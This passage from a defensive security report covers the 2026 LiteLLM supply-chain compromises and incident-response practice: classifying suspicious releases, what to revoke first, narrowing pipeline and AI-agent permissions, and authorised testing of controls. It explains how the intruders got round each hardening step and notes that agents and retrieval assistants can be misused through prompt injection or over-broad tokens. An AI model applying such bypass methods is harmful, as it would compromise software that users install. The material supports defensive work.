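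LiteLLM's first explanation of where the tokens came from was wrong or at least incomplete. On 21 October the company suspected that they came from the logs of an internal LiteLLM installation that was open to the internet. If it had secured only that installation, the master key would still have given access to the Agent Platform. LiteLLM has left the early updates online with a note about their errors, so other investigators can see how uncertain the first day's conclusions were.

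Expiring logs can make the backward trace harder. GitHub keeps audit entries for pushes for only seven days, so by 21 October a company with no other copy would have lost the entries for the branches created on the 10th.

The release could have received the verdict "malicious" after one phone call. How far the intruder had got would have remained undecided for days.

### When to act at once and when to act quietly

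Acting quietly means watching an intruder for a while to find all the accounts they use, then disabling those accounts at the same time. If staff disable one account immediately, the intruder may switch to another that staff don't know about, or start deleting evidence. But the intruder can do more damage while staff watch.

Waiting makes sense only if the damage isn't growing, the staff can see what the intruder does, and the intruder can't erase the logs or create new accounts. It also needs a deadline. An intruder who has read one low-value folder and been inactive since might meet these conditions for a day, but one with an organisation owner's token doesn't. If LiteLLM's staff had noticed the deleted runs on 10 October, they could have spent perhaps an hour copying logs and listing tokens before cutting off all access.

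By 21 October staff had no good reason to wait before withdrawing the release. Park, citing Wiz, reports about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. That averages about 475 a minute over the 103 minutes before PyPI froze the package. Withdrawing a legitimate release by mistake would only have left customers on the previous version for a few hours, so staff didn't need to be certain before acting.

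LiteLLM locked its public registries so that nobody could publish more images. Once it suspected that GitHub accounts had been stolen, it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it trusted, and temporarily made that account an owner. This stopped nearly everyone from working, but it meant the company didn't have to work out which of the removed accounts were safe. It also assumed that the intruder had every token in the organisation.

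The last Docker images stayed online for 57 minutes after PyPI froze the package, because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. A company can prepare for this by listing every place it publishes releases and making sure someone on duty can withdraw a release from each one.

### What to revoke first

A sensible order starts with the access that can do the most new damage:

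1. Block publishing, or whatever else is harming people outside the company.
2. Disable owner and administrator accounts that the intruder may control, including their tokens and open sessions. Otherwise the intruder can reverse the later steps.
3. Close the original way in, together with any system that stores other credentials.
4. Replace everything the intruder could have read from those systems, starting with the credentials that give the widest access.
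5. Try each old credential to confirm that it no longer works.

Keys to AI models don't usually help an intruder get back into a pipeline, but the bills from their misuse grow so fast that someone should disable the keys during the earlier steps instead of waiting for the fourth.

Suppose LiteLLM had discovered the theft on 11 October and replaced only the owner's token. The Agent Platform needed a GitHub token, so staff would have given it the new one. The intruder could then have used the old master key to enter the platform and take that token. Replacing only the master key would also have failed, because the intruder already had tokens for three people. After an incomplete change, an intruder can return if any credential they still hold gives access to the new ones.

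Aqua Security and Grafana Labs both made incomplete credential changes earlier in 2026. LiteLLM made a simpler mistake in May, when it identified the key that needed revoking but didn't revoke it. A list of credentials to replace should therefore record who confirmed that each old one no longer works and when they tested it. The case should stay open until every entry is complete.

After the October attack, Jensen and Wang reported that LiteLLM was revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no particular reason to suspect. It also replaced the key it used to sign its images, the first of several changes to its release process.

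### Downloads, infected machines and stolen keys

The 49,000 downloads don't measure the number of victims. Park points out that the total includes downloads by mirrors (servers that keep copies of public packages) and by caches in CI/CD systems. One company's pipeline may also download the same version many times in an hour. But the count covers only PyPI, so it leaves out the container images. In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but a download count can't establish that.

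Like version 1.82.8 in March, the new release ran its malware whenever Python started. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys for AI models, including those in the LiteLLM gateway's database. A second component checked every hour for new instructions and repeated the theft, so victims had to remove it before they replaced their keys.

There is good evidence that the attacker used some of what the malware collected. According to Wiz's findings in Martin's report, about four and a half hours after the upload the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. LiteLLM had removed the last images nearly two hours earlier. Wiz compared the pattern to LLMjacking. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release, though a company may need longer than five days to discover a breach, and many never announce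 one.

Customers who installed the release had to investigate their own machines. KIberblick recommends looking for the installed files without starting Python, because starting Python would run the malware again. Checking the version with Python's package installer, the first step many people would take, would also run it because the installer is a Python program.

KIberblick also lists traces that a customer could search for:

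- connections to the web address that resembled LiteLLM's;
- Python programs that asked the cloud's metadata service for credentials;
- entries in the AWS log where the machine's role asked which identity it was using, around the time of installation;
- use of that role's credentials from outside the company's own systems.

None of these would reveal exactly what the thief took. The malware encrypted the data before sending it, so even a full recording of the network traffic would show only that data had left the machine. Restarting a container or clearing its temporary files could remove other traces. A customer who had run the release and found nothing should therefore have classified the theft as undecided and replaced every credential the machine could reach.

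### An urgent release that turns out to be genuine

Legitimate urgent releases share many of these first signs. In September 2026, a fault in LiteLLM 1.100.0 repeatedly crashed an enterprise customer's servers. On 9 September, the third day of the outages, LiteLLM copied a fix from a newer version into the old one and published it as 1.100.1. An alert for unplanned releases would have flagged that release too. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule in October to make such releases easier, so staff had reason to expect unusual releases in the week the malicious version appeared.

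Quillmere might face a similar case. At 5:52 a.m. one Tuesday, its pipeline publishes a new version of the booking form that hotels put on their websites. Marsh receives an alert at 6:10. The release came from Dekker, an engineer who joined twelve days ago and had never released anything before. The change came from a branch that existed for forty minutes, somebody deleted an earlier run, and Visser's account overrode the rule requiring a full set of tests.

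Marsh first saves the audit entries and the messages about the deleted run, which Quillmere's own server had stored. They show that the run failed after twenty seconds, before the step that receives the publishing password.

There is no authorisation record yet, but the day allowed for urgent repairs hasn't passed. Marsh finds a support ticket from 5:04 a.m., in which a hotel complains that the form is charging guests twice. This supports an innocent explanation but doesn't prove it, because an intruder could have sent the ticket as a pretext.

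Marsh phones Dekker and asks what happened that morning. Dekker describes a two-line correction to the payment code and admits deleting the failed run out of embarrassment. In a separate call, Visser remembers Dekker phoning at 5:30 and confirms approving the release and skipping the slower tests.

The only change in the published version is the two-line correction. The pipeline took the code from Quillmere's own repository, and the published file's hash matches the one the run produced. Dekker's token came from a 5:15 sign-in on a company laptop, confirmed by phone, and Dekker used it only for this correction and its release. Marsh classifies the operation as authorised and asks Dekker to file the record, marked as late.

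Dekker's release and LiteLLM's still looked alike after the search for a request and approval, because in each case one engineer's account had started the release and another's had approved it. The phone calls distinguished them, but the code comparison was still necessary because an intruder could have changed the source the pipeline used even if Dekker and Visser were both telling the truth.

If neither engineer had answered the phone, Marsh would have had to classify the release as undecided. Withdrawing it would have brought back the double charges, so it would have been better to read the two changed lines, check the published file against them, and leave the correction in place. Marsh could still have disabled Dekker's token until Dekker called back.

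## Limiting what pipeline tools may do

A company can avoid some investigations by giving each job and account only the access its work requires. A thief then gets less from a stolen credential, as happened when Storm-2949 stole a virtual machine's token, and attempts to go beyond that access may leave refused requests in the logs. These limits also get in the way of ordinary work, and each can fail.

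### Short-lived credentials

Many pipelines store a publishing password that works from anywhere until someone replaces it. Trusted Publishing, a feature of PyPI, removes the need for one. The project's owner tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement naming the repository and workflow. PyPI compares the statement with the owner's settings and, if they match, returns a short-lived token. Cloud providers offer a similar exchange and can also check the branch, so a workflow that an intruder pushes on a new branch gets no access.

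This restriction makes publishing less flexible. Engineers can't publish from a laptop when the CI/CD service is down, and renaming the workflow file stops releases until someone updates the settings. The check also accepts every branch in a repository if its rule names only the repository. Anyone who can start the approved workflow, or run code inside it as the TanStack attackers did, gets a genuine token.

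### Exact versions and a waiting period

A pipeline that names the exact commit of each shared component is safe from moved version labels like those on trivy-action. But someone has to review and accept every update, or the pipeline will keep running old code with known flaws. Naming the commit doesn't help if the component downloads further code when it runs.

After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to add a waiting period before LiteLLM's pipeline adopts a new version of any package. A day may be long enough. PyPI removed or froze each of LiteLLM's own malicious releases within six hours, so customers who waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided them all.

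Waiting before installing a new version only works if somebody else examines it in the meantime, which researchers can do without installing it in a working pipeline. Waiting also delays urgent fixes. LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can work out an attack from a public fix before customers have upgraded. A company therefore needs a quick way to exempt security fixes, and whoever grants the exemption should check that the fix is real, because an attacker can label a malicious release a security fix.

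### Separate machines and approved destinations

Code from outsiders should run on a machine that holds no secrets and shares no cache with the machine that builds releases. This makes builds slower, because the release machine has to download and build everything again. The separation fails if the release job installs a file produced on the machine that ran the outside code.

A list of allowed destinations stops a job from contacting any other address. Quillmere's training job needs only the company's storage and the model registry, so its list would be short. A researcher who tries several new libraries and datasets a week would have to keep asking for additions.

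Broad entries make the list much weaker, because attackers can rent addresses from the same cloud providers. Many builds also need GitHub's API, which the Gheist attackers used as their outbound route. For storage, Quillmere should allow its own account instead of the provider's addresses. That rule would have blocked the second copy of the nightly tickets if it was going to a thief's account.

### Logins and limited retrieval

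Requiring a login on a job interface keeps out strangers like those who submitted jobs to open Ray clusters. But staff then have to distribute and replace the credentials, and older scripts stop working until someone updates them.

Requiring a login may also fail to protect a tool. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Hundreds also had a flaw that let an outsider open a session on one interface with an arbitrary token. The scan covered gateways to AI models, not job schedulers, but both have the same weakness when administrators keep the default settings, so a closed network is still necessary.

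The usual advice for retrieval is to let an assistant read only what the person asking may read. At Quillmere, the people asking are hotel staff, who have no accounts in the company's file store. The file connector should therefore read only the published help pages, and the ticket connector only the tickets from that person's hotel. Somebody would first have to sort the shared folders, which nobody has found time to do. The assistant would also give poorer answers whenever the useful file is outside the permitted folder, and these limits don't stop prompt injection.

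### What AI agents may start

An agent that labels bug reports doesn't need to run commands. An agent that writes code needs more freedom, but it can work under its own account that is only allowed to propose changes. A person then starts any job that publishes software, retrains a model or grants access.

LiteLLM's Agent Platform had no such limit and held the organisation owner's token. The October intruder could have done far less with a token that could only propose changes in a few repositories.

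Human approval can delay work, because an agent that finishes at midnight may have to wait until morning. Companies rely on agents for a good deal of work. On 27 May, the day the platform's key leaked, LiteLLM published a post about building a background agent to cover 30% of its backlog.

An agent can accidentally bypass the limit if its proposed change automatically starts a workflow that has permissions the agent lacks. The company therefore has to treat the agent's branches like an outsider's and run their tests without access to secrets.

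### Narrowing Quillmere's retraining job

Quillmere's three Sunday jobs share one token, which is valid from 1 a.m. to 1 p.m. Suppose the ticket system holds one year of tickets, and the storage holds training files and models from 48 earlier weeks. The token can read and change everything in that storage. Quillmere could narrow this access in four steps:

1. A small export program, on its own machine, copies the tickets closed in the past seven days to a folder.
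2. The preparation job can read only that folder, and can write one cleaned training file.
3. The training job can read that file and the previous model. It can add one new model but can't overwrite anything.
4. The scheduler gives each job its own credential, which expires after an hour, and renews it while the job is running.

The table shows what a thief could do with a token copied from the training machine at 4 a.m.:

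| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raw tickets the thief could read | 212,000 | 0 |
| Cleaned tickets the thief could read | About 197,000, in 48 files | About 4,100, in one file |
| Old training files the thief could change | 48 | 0 |
| Old models the thief could copy | 48 | 1 |
| Old models the thief could replace | 48 | 0 |
| Time until the token expires | 9 hours | Up to 1 hour |

An attacker on the preparation machine could still read the week's 4,100 raw tickets, and one who stayed for a year would collect nearly all 212,000. An attacker who controls the training machine can also keep copying the renewed credentials, or tamper with the new model as the job writes it. The export program still needs access to every ticket, so Quillmere has only moved that permission to a simpler machine.

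The change would also make it much harder to copy a few hundred extra tickets each Sunday unnoticed, because requests for older tickets would fail and the sudden refusals would be easy to spot.

Setting this up might take an engineer three days. Marsh would also have to ask for temporary access before reprocessing a full year, and somebody would have to make sure the access ended afterwards.

### What LiteLLM changed after March 2026

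LiteLLM offers an unusual test of such measures because attackers compromised its releases twice in seven months. Within three days of the March attack, according to Dholakia and Jaff, the company had replaced its exposed keys, deleted about 6,000 open branches that an attacker might have misused, and pinned its GitHub Actions components to specific versions. According to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*, the company paused all releases for a week while it rebuilt its pipeline. Dholakia reports in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that the new pipeline was ready by 30 March.

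| Change after March | What it was meant to stop | How the October intruder got round it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests and security scans | A compromised scanner reading release credentials | Took tokens through workflows on new branches of internal repositories |
| A separate repository for releases | Access to release credentials from everyday code | Used the organisation owner's token, which worked on both |
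| Trusted Publishing | Uploads with a stolen PyPI password | Ran the approved release workflow |
| Signed container images | Fake images from outside the pipeline | Had the real pipeline sign them |
| Docker release labels that nobody can move | Changes to a published release | Published a new version |
| Deletion of old branches | Misuse of forgotten branches | Created new ones |

Most of the new measures were meant to stop another direct upload with stolen publishing credentials. They depended on the honesty of the people who controlled the repositories, but an intruder with the owner's token could act as one of them.

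The hardening still made the attack more difficult, because the October intruder had to take conspicuous steps that an alert could have caught. It also gave LiteLLM time and evidence, but LiteLLM didn't use either before the release.

### The relaxed approval rule

Requiring approval on a device in LiteLLM's office protects releases because a thief can't approve one with a token copied from a server. But someone has to be near the device, which is inconvenient when customers are waiting for a fix.

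The temporary rule that replaced the device still required two people to approve, but the intruder had stolen both engineers' tokens by the same method. A second approval adds much less protection when the same method of theft works on both approvers.

The device might not have stopped the release, since Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the intruder could have used the owner's token to remove that rule too. Nobody reacted in time to the intruder's change to the release repository that morning, so a second visible change would have helped only if it had set off an alarm. The timing doesn't settle the question either. The intruder had the owner's token from 10 October and published during the week when the rule was relaxed, but may have needed those days to prepare the malicious version.

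LiteLLM could have met the same need with less risk by giving a second device to an approver who works different hours. If a company relaxes the rule, the exception should cover named releases and end automatically. Somebody should also phone one of the engineers before each release goes out. Most importantly, no single account, including the owner's, should be able to remove the rule.

### What LiteLLM changed next

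LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. LiteLLM says it stopped using a stored key on 15 November and began signing with temporary credentials that identify the workflow. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) show that customers can now check that a signature came from one named workflow on the main branch of the release repository. A thief can no longer copy a signing key and use it elsewhere, but the October intruder used LiteLLM's real release pipeline, so a similar attack could still produce a valid signature.

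LiteLLM's new timetable may make unusual releases easier to spot. The company moved regular releases from Saturday to Tuesday morning, starting in the week of 2 November (*Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot*, 2026). A regular release at 4:40 a.m. Pacific time on a Wednesday, when the October version came out, would now look out of place. The company is also trying out a version with longer support for one month. If customers can stay on it for longer, there may be fewer reasons to relax the approval rule, though LiteLLM doesn't give this as its purpose.

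Two other projects address flaws in LiteLLM itself. The security company Trail of Bits looked for vulnerabilities in the code and proposed fixes. LiteLLM also opened a private registry where customers can get fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before the public does. Both projects are useful, but neither would stop someone with an owner's token.

### Published advice and the evidence behind it

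Mandiant's September 2026 guide warns that attackers also target developers' own computers, using personalised deception, malicious editor extensions and lookalike packages to steal keys and active sessions. Limits on a job's permissions don't protect a session that an engineer has already opened. *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026) concentrates on stolen credentials and covers trusted publishing, release approvals and revocation. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* highlights packages that don't match their public source code. LiteLLM's October version had this mismatch.

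The 2024 guidance from CISA and its partners covers whole networks and gives more weight to central logs and a baseline of normal activity. Like Mandiant and Zanki, it starts from the problem that the attacker may already have valid access or control a tool that the company trusts. The guides differ mainly in where they advise looking for that access. A company that publishes software could begin with Zanki's topics, but it would also need CISA's advice on logs to find out whether someone had bypassed the controls.

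Incidents support some measures much better than others:

| Measure | Evidence from incidents | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions | Moved labels couldn't affect workflows that named a commit; LiteLLM says its official image escaped the March attack because it fixed its libraries' versions | Good |
| A one-day wait before updates | PyPI removed or froze each malicious LiteLLM version within six hours | Good, though only for attacks that someone discovers quickly |
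| Confirming that old keys no longer work | LiteLLM, Aqua Security and Grafana Labs all left a usable credential behind | Good |
| Login on job interfaces | Attackers used open Ray clusters for years | Good against strangers, weak against stolen credentials |
| Trusted Publishing | It closed the route that the March attackers used, but the October intruder used the pipeline | Moderate |
| Allowed destinations | An unexpected address exposed the tj-actions attack, but Gheist used GitHub itself | Mixed |
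| Approval on a separate device | The October release followed a relaxation of the rule, but the owner's token could have removed it | Weak |
| Narrow permissions for agents | The Agent Platform's token gave the October intruder control of every repository | One clear case |
| Retrieval limited by user | Mostly product tests and demonstrations | Mainly judgement |

Approval devices may be effective even though the evidence for them is weak. Companies may never publish reports of attacks that the devices stopped, while failures often become public.

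### Testing the controls with authorised exercises

A company can have someone test its controls. Before the test, the owner of each system signs a record of what the testers may do, which accounts they may use, when they must finish and who can stop them. The testers also need to follow the rules of suppliers such as GitHub and the cloud provider. A manager should be able to find the record, but the staff who handle alerts should not, because people who expect a test watch more closely.

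The actions should imitate an attack without its harm. Testers can read a ticket invented for the exercise or send an empty file to a server that Quillmere controls but hasn't approved as a destination. They shouldn't copy customers' records or publish anything that customers could install. Results from one exercise at Quillmere might look like this:

| Harmless action | Blocked | Recorded | Time to notice |
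|---|---|---|---|
| Use a cancelled key | Yes | Yes | 4 minutes |
| Request a publishing token from a new branch | Yes | Yes | Never |
| Submit a job with an engineer's account from an unfamiliar address | No | Yes | 6 hours |
| Read an invented old ticket with the preparation credential | Yes | No | Never |
| Send an empty file to an unapproved server | No | No | Never |

The controls blocked three of the five actions, the logs recorded three, and staff noticed two, after about three hours on average. That average leaves out the three actions nobody noticed, so Quillmere should report the share of actions noticed alongside it.

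The last row is the most urgent because Quillmere neither blocked nor recorded the transfer. The refused ticket is less dangerous, but without a log entry, staff would miss the warning that narrow permissions are supposed to provide. Once both problems are fixed, the testers should repeat their actions, then try others that the engineers haven't prepared for.

If staff notice something during the exercise, they should treat it as real until the manager has checked the signed record, because an intruder can also claim to be a tester. Afterwards, the testers remove their jobs, files and credentials, and someone else confirms that all of these are gone.

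### Slower research and workarounds

Researchers may object, with good reason, that strict controls slow them down so much that they start sharing passwords or copying data to their laptops. Quillmere's jobs share a token because that saved an engineer an afternoon, and LiteLLM relaxed its own approval rule to publish faster. Because nobody monitors such workarounds, they can leave a company worse off than a looser rule would have.

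Fixes can also be delayed for reasons other than controls. During LiteLLM's September outage, one process at a customer used 61 GB of memory and thousands of requests failed. LiteLLM had merged a fix on 3 September but left it out of the stable version released on 5 September. It published the corrected version on 9 September. The company blames poor testing and a mistaken assumption about the fault, and doesn't mention its approval rule.

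The time spent on approvals also depends on where a company puts the controls. Suppose Quillmere runs 25 experiments and one release a week, and a second approval takes someone ten minutes. Approving everything would take 4 hours and 20 minutes a week, while approving only the release would take ten minutes. Quillmere could let researchers run any code they like on machines that have no publishing credentials, no raw tickets and a fixed spending limit. It would require a second approval only for releases, access to guests' names and changes to permissions.

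Quillmere should also record how often people ask for exceptions and how long they wait. Long waits are a reason to add another approver or change the rule. If nobody asks for exceptions, people may have found a way round the control.

The objection is strongest for lists of allowed destinations on research machines, because the addresses change every few days and a strict list would constantly interrupt work. Quillmere could give those machines wider internet access and protect the data by having researchers use invented tickets until an experiment needs real ones.
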